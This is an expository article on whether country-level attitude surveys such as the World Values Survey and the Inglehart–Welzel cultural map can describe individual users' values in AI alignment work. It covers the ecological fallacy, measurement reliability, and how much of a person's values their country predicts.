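# Can cross-national attitude surveys stand in for individual users' values in alignment research?

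## What are cross-national values surveys, and how did alignment researchers come to use them?

In a cross-national values survey, interviewers ask samples of adults in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morality. Social scientists built these surveys to compare societies and track how they change. Since about 2023, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have also used them as a record of the human values that a language model should reflect. Much of this work uses the World Values Survey (WVS), often through a map that places each country on two axes of values.

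When pollsters asked Russians to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 83 percent chose the strong economy, according to *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). A chatbot that inferred its users' values from that result would be right about most Russians but wrong about a Russian woman who values a good democracy more and asks for help planning an essay on her country's future.

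The question is whether scores that describe countries can also describe one user, or serve as the preference target for a model that works for that user. A preference target is a description of what people want, which developers train or prompt a model to match or use to score it.

### Who answers the surveys, and what they answer

The WVS grew out of the European Values Study (EVS), which began in 1981. In each country, a local organisation interviews adults, usually face to face, using a common questionnaire in the local language. The samples match the national population in age, sex, occupation and region, according to *Values Change the World*, a World Values Survey brochure from the late 2000s. The topics include religion, gender roles, work, democracy, tolerance of other groups and personal well-being. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti,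 2020) counts 60 countries, 258 questions and more than 85,000 respondents in the sixth wave (2010–2014), with at least 1,000 people in each country. More than 450,000 people in 120 countries have taken part since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and the organisers planned to run it through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)* page.

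These sample sizes suit the surveys' purpose. A simple random sample of 1,200 people estimates a national percentage to within about three points, but it doesn't show how any particular person outside the sample would answer.

The EVS covers Europe with a similar questionnaire. FORS's *EVS in a nutshell* lists 16 countries in the 1981 round and 37 in the 2017 round. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* describes an agreement under which the EVS has run surveys in Europe and the WVS elsewhere since 2017. Their joint file for 2017 to 2022 covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions. A longer merged file, the Integrated Values Surveys, goes back to 1981 and contains 466 national surveys from 118 countries and territories, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Most AI studies that use the map start from this merged file or the WVS alone.

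Three other instruments appear in the same literature. The European Social Survey (ESS) is a separate academic programme that has questioned random samples of residents aged 15 and over roughly every two years since 2002. It covers politics, trust, immigration and well-being, and usually samples one to three thousand people per country. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970, mostly about their jobs. He used the country averages to derive dimensions such as individualism and "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power.

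The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed his Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the values of individuals. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The ESS includes a 21-item version, and the WVS has included a ten-item one. The 40-item version scores each respondent on ten values, which the software reference site RDocumentation lists as power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranges these values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

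### How the cultural map is made

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced WVS responses to two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe both dimensions in terms of societies. Traditional societies stress religion, parental authority and national pride, while societies near the survival end put economic and physical security first, trust strangers less and tolerate outsiders less. Their map of societies along these dimensions illustrates their version of modernization theory, which links such values to economic development.

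The statistical tool is factor analysis. Suppose that people who rate God as very important also tend to reject abortion and to be very proud of their nation. An analyst can account for this pattern by supposing that one unobserved dimension, called a factor, pushes all three answers in the same direction. A question's loading is the strength of its tie to the factor. Most versions of the map use a close relative of factor analysis called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most across the rows of the data table, then a second sum that varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. These components describe differences between whatever the rows represent, so if each row is a country, they describe how countries differ.

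The map uses ten questions. A question list titled *Inglehart's values* assigns five to each axis. The table also shows the lowest and highest national averages in the sixth wave.

| Question | Answer scale | Axis | Lowest and highest country mean (De Benedictis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 very happy to 4 not at all happy | Survival / self-expression | Mexico 1.39, Iraq 2.26 |
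| Trust in most people | 1 can be trusted, 2 need to be careful | Survival / self-expression | Netherlands 1.33, Philippines 1.97 |
| Signing a petition | 1 have done to 3 would never do | Survival / self-expression | New Zealand 1.19, Azerbaijan 2.86 |
| Homosexuality justifiable | 1 never to 10 always | Survival / self-expression | Armenia 1.13, Sweden 8.47 |
| Post-materialist index (order and stable prices against free speech and a say in government) | 1 to 3 | Survival / self-expression | Tunisia 1.28, Sweden 2.24 |
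| Importance of God | 1 not at all to 10 very | Traditional / secular-rational | China 3.48, Yemen 9.87 |
| Abortion justifiable | 1 never to 10 always | Traditional / secular-rational | Pakistan 1.52, Sweden 8.00 |
| National pride | 1 very proud to 4 not at all proud | Traditional / secular-rational | Ghana 1.06, Taiwan 2.18 |
| More respect for authority | 1 good thing to 3 bad thing | Traditional / secular-rational | Ghana 1.06, Japan 2.73 |
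| Autonomy index (obedience and faith against independence and determination in children) | 1 to 5 | Traditional / secular-rational | Yemen 2.07, Japan 4.26 |

Because the scales have different lengths, the analyst first standardises each answer by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Published procedures differ after that step. De Benedictis and colleagues follow Inglehart's 1990s procedure and average the answers by country before extracting components, which gives them a table of 54 rows and ten columns. Two components account for 71 percent of the variation in the table. The questions divide less cleanly between these components than they do in the official list. The importance of God, abortion, national pride and the autonomy index all contribute to the component they identify with survival and self-expression.

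Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, follow the instructions on the WVS Association's website and average last. They extract the components from 393,536 individual responses and apply a varimax rotation, which turns the axes until each question loads mainly on one of them. Each respondent then gets two scores, PC1 for survival versus self-expression and PC2 for traditional versus secular-rational, which the authors rescale:

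x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A respondent with scores of 1 and −1 is placed at x = 2.19, y = −1.62. The rescaling stretches and shifts the map but adds no information. Component scores usually have a standard deviation of one, so 1.81 units along the horizontal axis correspond to roughly one standard deviation among respondents. To place a country on the map, the researchers average its respondents within each survey year and then average the years. Five countries are excluded because they have no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions, which leaves 107 points on the map.

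In this version, which uses individual answers, the two components account for 39 percent of the variation, compared with 71 percent when answers are averaged by country. The drop is mostly because people within a country also differ from one another, and averaging removes those differences before the analysis starts. The WVS brochure's figure of more than 70 percent refers specifically to cross-national variance. Using individual answers still does not make the axes dimensions of individual values, because pooling all countries mixes differences within countries with differences between them.

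Users of the map do not always keep track of whether the factor analysis was run on individuals' answers or on country averages. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes factor scores followed by country averages, while *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a factor analysis of national indicators. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) extract their components from the averages of 88 countries, then apply the same constants, 1.81 and 1.61, that Tao and colleagues apply to individuals' scores. Components from individual data and from country averages may differ in spread, so a unit on one map may not equal a unit on the other. The WVS Association itself shifts from countries to people when it writes, in its announcement of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), that "human belief systems boil down to these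 two major dimensions of cross-cultural variation".

### From national surveys to language models

Alignment researchers began using the surveys as their goals widened. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three goals: getting models to follow instructions, getting them to produce the answers human raters prefer, and getting them to respect human values, which it defines with reference to "the whole human collective". Anyone who adopts the last goal needs evidence of what humanity as a whole values. The surveys covered much of the world, were grounded in rigorous social science, and used multiple-choice questions, which make a model's answers easy to score.

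Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave these as their reasons for drawing on such surveys when they built GlobalOpinionQA. The dataset holds 2,556 questions, 2,203 of them from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS. For each question the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option and set it beside the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. The similarity of model m to country c is the average over n questions:

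S(m, c) = (1/n) · Σ [1 − JSD(P_m, P_c)]

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. The comparison therefore reflects the spread of opinion in a country, but not which citizen holds which opinion.

The answers from Anthropic's model were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asking it how someone from a given country would respond did bring them closer to that country's answers, but sometimes crudely. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a probability of 73.9 percent to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable". About 31 percent of Russian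 respondents chose the first answer and 42 percent the second. The paper includes warnings that later users have not always repeated. It calls averaging by country a simplification, says that the surveys have limited validity for language models because they were not designed for that purpose, and describes its aim as measuring representation rather than prescribing it.

Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the map. They asked each model the ten questions, telling it to answer as an "average human being" and varying that phrase in ten ways for all but GPT-3. They standardised the answers with the means and standard deviations from the human survey data, applied the human loadings and the same rescaling, and measured each model's straight-line distance to each country. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were toward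 the self-expression side of the map.

The researchers then tried what they call cultural prompting, in which the model answers as someone born and living in a named country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71 percent of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The researchers caution that a model's answers to survey questions may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

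Other researchers moved from measuring models' values toward setting targets for them. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models up to GPT-5 with 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions. Since no model can match every country at once, they used the average human distribution of opinion as a hypothetical "ideal goal" and judged whether models were over- or under-aligned with each country relative to that goal.

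By 2026 alignment researchers were using the surveys in several kinds of work. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) places countries and models on the map for each survey wave to see whether models track national change. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this research to fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further to change its answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) builds artificial respondents from the two dimensions. It treats the ten questions as defining meaningful differences "within and across populations", though the validation it cites concerns differences across societies.

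### Four uses of the same numbers

These studies use survey data for four different jobs, sometimes more than one in the same paper, and the jobs need different evidence.

An audit checks whether a model's answers resemble a country's average answers. If the samples are good and the questions comparable, it can show that GPT-4o's default answers are near Finland's mean and far from Jordan's, however much individual Jordanians differ.

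Researchers also use the map to decide which dimensions to study. *Measuring the Machine* selects questions from the two axes to find ones on which its countries differ. Choosing dimensions this way doesn't attribute values to anyone, but researchers may miss disagreements on dimensions they didn't choose.

A developer has to choose a model's default behaviour before having any information about the user, and a national or global average is one option. Such a default could be defensible even if it misdescribes many people, because it only has to do better than the other possible defaults. The choice is partly moral. A survey can show that 31 percent of a country dissents, but not how much weight the dissenters should get, and Durmus and colleagues say they do not know what to do about such disagreement.

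Describing an individual user is the most demanding use of survey data, and researchers can easily slip into it. Tao and colleagues measure distances to national averages, but they worry about harms to individuals, such as "misrepresenting the user to their readers" when people write with a model's help. Their remedy is to prompt the model to respond like an average person from a given country. This could backfire for the Russian woman with the essay. On her question, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the strong economy only 1.35 percent when the prompt named no country, so it was already closer to her view. A prompt that moved it toward the Russian average would have moved it away from her, but an audit based on national averages would have counted the change as an improvement.

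### What it takes to describe one user

Psychologists would treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures, for the use they make of it. The same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Drawing on the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, Nguyen and Ahmad treat reliability, which is whether a repeated measurement gives about the same result, as necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, a perfectly repeatable survey could measure the values of Russia as a country well but those of an individual Russian poorly.

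To infer the woman's wishes from Russia's coordinates, a researcher has to establish four things. The first is that the country-level dimensions also exist among individuals, meaning that answers that go together across nations also go together across people. National averages can't show whether they do. De Benedictis and colleagues imagine two countries where half the people believe in God and half trust others. All the believers trust others in one country and none do in the other, yet the national averages are identical. A researcher who uses single questions, as in GlobalOpinionQA, can skip this step but not the other three.

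A country's score also has to be informative about its members. Even if the axis exists among individuals, Russians may be spread along most of it. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that members of different religions within a society differ much less than countries do, which suggests that nationality matters a good deal. But that finding compares groups, so it doesn't show how much individuals within each group differ.

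The questions have to mean the same thing in every country, or a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in values. Whether someone has signed a petition depends partly on conviction, but also on whether anyone circulates petitions and what happens to people who sign them. Missing answers give some reason for concern. In the sixth wave, De Benedictis and colleagues found that more than 30 percent of answers were missing for the question about petitions in Algeria and the question about homosexuality in Yemen.

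Finally, general values have to predict what someone wants from an AI. None of the ten questions is about machines, or about whether an answer should be brief, cautious, blunt or neutral. The Russian woman's belief in democracy might lead her to want a chatbot that argues her side, or just as easily one that makes the best case it can for a strong economy so that she can answer it in her essay.

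## Do patterns found between countries hold for the people within them?

Patterns found between countries do not necessarily hold for the people within them, and patterns in values often hold only weakly. Countries where many people sign petitions tend to be countries where many people accept homosexuality, which is why both questions belong to the survival versus self-expression axis. But within a country, the people who sign petitions may not be the ones who accept homosexuality. Assuming they are is an example of the ecological fallacy, which means inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups.

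### Race, birthplace and literacy in the 1930 census

By 1950, American sociologists who wanted to know why individuals voted as they did, committed crimes or had children often had only percentages for cities or states, so they correlated those. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, W. S. Robinson tested whether correlations between areas match those between individuals. He used the 1930 US census, which let him calculate both.

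Robinson's tables cover 97 million people aged ten and over. About 16 percent of Black Americans were illiterate, against 3 percent of white Americans. The rate was 10 percent among people born abroad and 3 percent among people born in the United States. Among individuals, illiteracy therefore has a small positive correlation with being Black and with being born abroad. Robinson then correlated the percentages for the 48 states, and again for the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions.

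| Correlation between illiteracy and | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the correlation with illiteracy across areas has the same sign as the correlation among individuals, but it is about four times as large across states and nearly five times as large across divisions. For birthplace, the sign is reversed. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, but they tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate, so states with many immigrants had little illiteracy.

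Robinson traced the problem to the fact that a region's percentages don't show how many people have both traits. In New England, 1.1 percent of people were Black and 3.6 percent were illiterate. Those figures would be the same whether all Black New Englanders were illiterate, none were, or, as the census shows, about 5 percent were.

In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian reported that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across states should be −0.46 instead of −0.53. The correlation is still negative across states and positive among individuals, so his argument still holds.

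A second criticism is of the conclusions people drew from Robinson's work. *Response*, a reanalysis of his data that models individuals and states together, finds that Jim Crow education laws had strong effects on illiteracy, most of all for Black Americans. Robinson's own tables are consistent with this. In the four northern and western divisions he prints in full, about 4 percent of Black residents were illiterate, compared with 19 percent in the other five, which include the South. The white rate was just under 3 percent in both groups. The individual correlation of 0.203 therefore depends heavily on where people lived, and a researcher who looked only at individuals would miss the laws that produced much of it. In values research, a correlation among individual Swedes may likewise not hold among individual Ghanaians.

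The error was known before Robinson's article and before it was called the "ecological fallacy." Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes a passage that credits the term to Selvin in 1958 and points to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike on the same mistake.

### How the two levels combine

Robinson also gave an equation that connects the levels. Rearranged, and with countries as the groups, it reads:

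r_total = η_X · η_Y · r_between + √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_within

X and Y are the answers to two questions. The symbols mean the following:

- r_total is the correlation across all respondents, pooled without regard to country.
- r_between is the correlation between the country averages, with each country weighted by its number of respondents.
- r_within is the correlation among people in the same country, which an analyst gets by subtracting the country average from each answer first.
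- η_X² is the share of the total variation in X that lies between countries, and η_X is its square root. η_Y² and η_Y are the same for Y.

Suppose that 15 percent of the variation in each answer lies between countries, that the country averages correlate at 0.8, and that the answers of people in the same country correlate at 0.1. Then:

r_total = 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.085 ≈ 0.21

On a chart of countries, the two answers would seem to reflect one underlying value, but among people in the same country, one answer would account for only 1 percent of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). More than half of the pooled figure of 0.21 comes from differences between countries, but it is easy to mistake for a fact about individuals because it is calculated from individual answers.

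The pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign. If r_within were −0.1, r_total would be 0.12 − 0.085, or about 0.04. The pooled data would show a faint positive relation even though the relation within countries was, on average, negative. Analysing individuals therefore protects against the ecological fallacy only if the analyst also separates out the countries.

The size of the groups matters too. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.773 to 0.946 when he merged the states into divisions, because larger areas average away more of the differences between people. The cultural map similarly groups countries into zones such as Protestant Europe and Latin America. Patterns across a handful of zones will usually look tidier than patterns across a hundred countries, but they leave out even more of the differences between individuals.

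Robinson showed that a correlation among areas can equal the one among individuals only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the correlation in the whole population. He thought the evidence was against this ever happening, because people in the same area are more alike than people in the population as a whole. He concluded that researchers could not validly substitute one correlation for the other.

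### The map's two axes among individuals

Factor analysis and principal component analysis both start from a table of correlations, so their results change when the correlations do. If every pair among five questions has the same correlation, r, the first component accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, and each question's loading is the square root of that share. At the country-level correlation of 0.8, the component accounts for 84 percent of the variation and the loadings are 0.92, compared with 28 percent and 0.53 at the within-country correlation of 0.1.

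Most of a loading of 0.53 is automatic, because each question is a fifth of the average it is correlated with. Five unrelated questions would still each correlate at 0.45 with their average.

The real map shows the same kind of drop. Its two axes account for 71 percent of the variation in country averages but 39 percent of the variation in pooled individual answers. These percentages are the average of the questions' squared loadings, so if each question were tied to just one axis, a typical loading would be about 0.84 in the country analysis and 0.62 in the individual one. The same two axes still appear in the individual analysis, but each question is a much weaker indicator of a person's position than of a country's.

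The individual analysis still mixes differences between countries with differences within them, but the decomposition allows a rough estimate of the correlation within countries. If the ten questions form two unrelated sets of five, with equal correlations inside each set, the published shares imply an average correlation of 0.64 between country averages and 0.24 between pooled individual answers. The correlation within countries is then 0.17 if 15 percent of the variation lies between countries, and 0.10 if 25 percent does. These estimates are only a guide, because the real questions don't divide so neatly and the two analyses cover different survey waves. They suggest that the axes probably exist among people in the same country, but are weak.

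This matters when a developer infers views that a user hasn't stated. Suppose the Russian woman from the opening example tells a chatbot that she has signed a petition. At a correlation of 0.17, signing petitions accounts for about 3 percent of the variation among Russians in how acceptable they find homosexuality. The chatbot would learn almost nothing about her view of homosexuality, even though both questions are on the same axis of the map.

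Artificial respondents built from the two dimensions have the same problem. A developer might create a "self-expression" persona who is happy, trusts others, signs petitions, accepts homosexuality and puts free speech before stable prices. If each of these traits split a country in half and the answers correlated at 0.17, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no answers (the beta-binomial) would predict that only about one person in ten has all five. Another one in ten would have none, and the other eight would have a mixture that neither this persona nor its opposite represents.

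Inglehart and Welzel report in *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010) that the same two axes emerged from the surveys of 1990, 1995–1998 and 2000–2001, even though the second round added 23 countries. They also note that Schwartz sorted 76 countries into very similar groups using different questions, samples and analysis. This is good evidence that the map captures lasting differences between countries. But every replication compares countries, so none tests whether the answers are correlated within a country.

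Survey answers can form an axis across countries even if they are only weakly related among individuals, because something about a country can shift several answers at once. For example, rising prosperity could lead some people to sign petitions and others to become more tolerant. Both national averages would rise, moving the country along the axis, even if few people changed in both ways.

*How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons* explains that methodologists call a construct isomorphic when it has an equivalent meaning at the country and individual levels. Isomorphism has to be tested, and the results may differ between instruments. Schwartz wrote his questionnaire to measure individuals, so there is more reason to use it than the map to describe one person. In 2010, Ronald Fischer and colleagues compared the structure of Schwartz's values at the two levels and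 found the structures broadly similar but not identical.

Hofstede took the opposite route, from country averages to dimensions, and he warned that the dimensions describe countries and should not be used to describe persons. Alignment researchers have mostly followed the literal warning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the WVS to ten language models and compared the answers with national averages. The models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The paper calls equating culture with country a "gross simplification", but it compares the models with countries, which is the level at which Hofstede's dimensions apply. His warning applies when someone takes the result to show that these models suit Dutch or Japanese users.

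### Seligson's charge against Inglehart

The best-known dispute about levels of analysis in this literature concerns democracy. Inglehart argued that stable democracies rest on a "civic culture" of trust in other people, satisfaction with life and opposition to revolutionary change. Across countries, these three attitudes were closely correlated. In his model, the coefficients linking them to a common index were 0.60 for trust, 0.79 for life satisfaction and −0.81 for support for revolutionary change. The index was strongly related to how many years a country had been democratic.

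In *The Renaissance of Political Culture or the Renaissance of the Ecological Fallacy?* (2002), the political scientist Mitchell Seligson went back to the individual answers behind Inglehart's country averages. The sociologists Robinson discussed had to rely on data for whole areas, but Inglehart had interviews with thousands of people and still averaged their answers by country.

Seligson first looked at whether the three attitudes go together within countries. In the 1990 World Values Survey he could calculate 127 correlations between pairs of them. Only 62 were statistically significant, and 13 of those were in the wrong direction. Spain, Norway and Czechoslovakia were the only countries where all three pairs were significantly related. Even in Britain and Canada, where one would most expect a civic culture, only one pair was related, at a correlation of 0.10.

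He then tested whether trusting people are more committed to democracy. Using a 1996 survey with over 18,000 interviews in 17 Latin American countries, he compared trust with a preference for democracy over authoritarian government. The relation was significant in six countries and never stronger than 0.15. In Peru, trust was nearly twice as high among people who preferred authoritarian rule. In six Central American countries, he tested whether the three attitudes predict opposition to the suppression of protests, meetings and free speech. Seven of the 18 coefficients were significant, and six of those seven contradicted Inglehart's theory.

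Trust was related to democracy across 54 countries, but the relation disappeared when Seligson took income per head into account.

Counting significant results is a crude way to measure a relation, but it is informative here because a correlation of about 0.06 is enough for significance in a sample of 1,000 people, so a failed test usually means that the correlation was tiny. In Inglehart's favour, a single question measures an attitude with a lot of noise, which pulls individual-level correlations towards zero but largely cancels out of national averages. If each answer had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.1 would correspond to a true one of 0.2. Noise therefore explains part of the gap between individual-level and country-level correlations. But it cannot explain a correlation that is significant in the wrong direction, and it would have to be extreme to hide individual-level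 correlations anywhere near as strong as the country-level ones.

Inglehart and Welzel replied in *Political culture and democracy* that Seligson had committed a cross-level fallacy of his own by treating an individual's support for democracy as if it were the presence of democratic institutions, which only a country can have. They argued that nearly everyone everywhere speaks well of democracy, and that such opinions are often superficial unless tolerance, trust and participation go with them. This is a fair objection to Seligson's tests of who prefers democracy. It doesn't affect his first finding, that the three attitudes are barely related within most countries, because that test doesn't involve democratic institutions.

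Seligson had also asked how a political culture could produce democracy if it did not operate through individuals. Inglehart and Welzel's book *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) contains a plausible answer. It describes how the share of Dutch people who said homosexuality was never justifiable fell gradually from 22 percent in 1981 to 7 percent in 1999, before parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2000. Institutions often change when public support passes a threshold, which depends on the number of supporters, not on whether those supporters are also trusting, happy or inclined to sign petitions. A country's average can therefore matter a great deal for its laws even if the attitudes that make up its "culture" are scattered among different citizens.

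By 2010 both sides accepted Robinson's conclusion that a relation at one level may not hold at another, which is the point that matters for an individual user. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel accept this but defend national averages as legitimate measurements, comparable to income per head, and reject the idea that averaging is itself a fallacy. Welzel and Inglehart later went further and argued that a country-level construct needs no coherence among individuals at all. That argument could defend the map as a description of countries, but to the extent that it succeeds, it weakens the case for placing a person on the map.

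### Precise for a country, vague for a person

Even where an axis does exist among individuals, a short questionnaire may locate a country on it accurately and a person hardly at all. The reason is reliability, which psychologists express as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. For k questions with an average correlation of r, a common estimate is:

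reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With five questions and a within-country correlation of roughly 0.17, this gives 0.5, so half of the variation in the scores would be noise from things like misheard questions, passing moods or opinions made up on the spot.

The standard error of one person's score on the five questions is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), or 0.71 standard deviations at a reliability of 0.5. For the average of a random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error is one standard deviation divided by √1,000, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The five questions therefore measure a country's average more than twenty times as precisely as they measure one person.

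On the version of the map that Tao and colleagues used, one standard deviation is about 1.81 units along the horizontal axis. The 95 percent margin of error would then be about 2.5 units in either direction for one respondent and about 0.1 for a country's average. The margin for one respondent is slightly more than the 2.42 units that separated GPT-4o from the average country before the researchers prompted it with a nationality. An audit can distinguish Finland from Jordan with five questions per axis, but a developer who asked one user the same five questions often could not tell which side of the map she was on.

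Real national averages behave as this arithmetic predicts. Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' scores on the two axes correlate at 0.95 and 0.92 from one survey wave to the next. The World Values Survey (WVS) and the Gallup World Poll asked about life satisfaction in 97 countries on slightly different scales, and their national averages correlated at 0.94. In 22 societies, the percentage of people who never or practically never attend religious services differed by an average of only 3.5 points between the WVS and the European Social Survey. These results concern averages, so they don't show that individuals answer consistently. A country's average can stay the same while many of its people change their answers in opposite directions, and the WVS cannot show whether they do, because it generally interviews new people in each wave.

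Raising the reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 would take nine times as many questions of the same quality, or 45 for each axis. This would reduce the standard error for one person to 0.32 standard deviations. A psychologist could ask a willing volunteer that many questions, but it is a lot to ask of someone using a chatbot for another task, such as planning an essay.

### When the step from countries to persons is safe

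Auditing a model against national averages requires no inferences about individuals. When a developer does need to infer an individual's view, the national average is a safe guide if nearly everyone in the country agrees. According to Inglehart and Welzel, the share of people who call God very important in their lives ranges from 3 percent in the most secular country to 98 percent in the most traditional. Guessing that a random citizen of the most traditional country holds this view would rarely be wrong. Near-unanimity on two questions also guarantees that most people hold both majority views. If 98 percent of a population hold one view and 95 percent hold another, at least 93 percent must hold both, because at most 7 percent can reject one or both. If 60 percent hold each view, the share holding both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

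When the public is divided and the researcher has only averages, inferring patterns among individuals requires an assumption about how groups differ. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* recounts that Goodman identified conditions for avoiding the fallacy only a few years after Robinson's article. The central condition is that the relation among individuals must not change with the make-up of the group. For example, petition-signers would have to be equally likely to accept homosexuality in countries with many signers and in countries with few, and so would people who don't sign. Values probably don't meet this condition, since someone who has never signed a petition is still likely to be more tolerant in Sweden than in Armenia. Steel, Tranmer and Holt, in *Unravelling Ecological Analysis*, describe a way to reduce the resulting bias by adjusting for other variables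 that characterise the groups, but this works only to the extent that those variables capture what makes the groups different.

Alignment researchers rarely need such repairs, because the WVS publishes its individual answers. They can run the ten-question analysis separately in each country to check whether the axes appear there. Seligson recommends multilevel models, which estimate relations among people and among countries at the same time. A developer who wants to guess a Russian user's opinion on one question from her opinion on another should use the correlation between the two among Russians, or ask the user directly if that correlation is close to zero.

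## How much does a person's country say about that person's values?

A person's country is a weak predictor of most of their values. Typically, only about a tenth of the variation in people's values is between countries, and the rest is among people in the same country. For religion and sexual morality, the share between countries is closer to 30 percent.

Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in a score that lies between countries:

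intraclass correlation = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Between-country variance measures how far national averages spread around the overall average, and within-country variance measures how far people spread around their own country's average. Suppose that on a ten-point question the between-country variance is 0.6 and the within-country variance is 4.4. The intraclass correlation, which is the between-country share of the total, is then 0.6 / 5.0, or 0.12. This is also the expected correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same country. At 0.12, one Russian's answer would account for about 1 percent of the variation in another's.

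The intraclass correlation measures how much knowing a person's country improves a guess about that person's values, and some guesses are accurate without that information. If 80 percent of people in every country held a certain view, the intraclass correlation would be zero, but guessing that a stranger held it would still be right 80 percent of the time.

### Estimates by subject

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, estimated that country accounts for a little over 10 percent of the variation in people's values on average. They used three surveys that measure values differently, so that the result would not depend on one questionnaire. The Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate the importance of values such as "social order" and "an exciting life", covered 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries. The Portrait Values Questionnaire covered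 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey covered 84,887 people from 62 countries.

Country accounted for more of the differences in how people rated conformity, tradition and security than in how they rated benevolence, universalism, stimulation and self-direction. For the single item "devout", meaning attached to religious faith, country accounted for about a quarter of the differences.

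Fischer and Schwartz also tested two ways the surveys might mislead. People may rate themselves against their compatriots, so a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country reports being disobedient, which would hide real differences between countries. People in some countries may also favour the ends of a scale or tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. The researchers concluded that neither habit explained their results.

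The average is low partly because people in different countries largely agree. Fischer and Schwartz found that values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important to most people everywhere. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) had earlier found similar agreement in how national samples rank the ten basic values. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the common order. A developer who knew nothing about a user could therefore start from this order, and learning the user's country would usually change it only slightly. These are rankings of averages, though, and plenty of people put tradition first.

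If a value is part of a national culture in a strong sense, people within a country should agree on it and people from different countries should disagree. Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity came close to this pattern.

Attitudes to particular subjects differ more between countries than abstract values do. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, used the intraclass correlation to measure how much of the variation in people's answers was between countries. They covered 243 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. They had 20 judges sort questions into subjects, then averaged the results for each subject. Country accounted for 31 percent of the variation on questions about sexuality and 26 percent on religion, but only 9 percent on science and technology and less than 10 percent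 on the qualities people want children to have. It accounted for no more than 50 percent on any question.

The cultural map includes questions from both ends of this range. Countries differ a great deal on its questions about homosexuality and the importance of God, but much less on the questions about children's qualities that make up its autonomy index. A country's position on the map is therefore a better clue to its citizens' answers on some questions than on others, even along the same axis.

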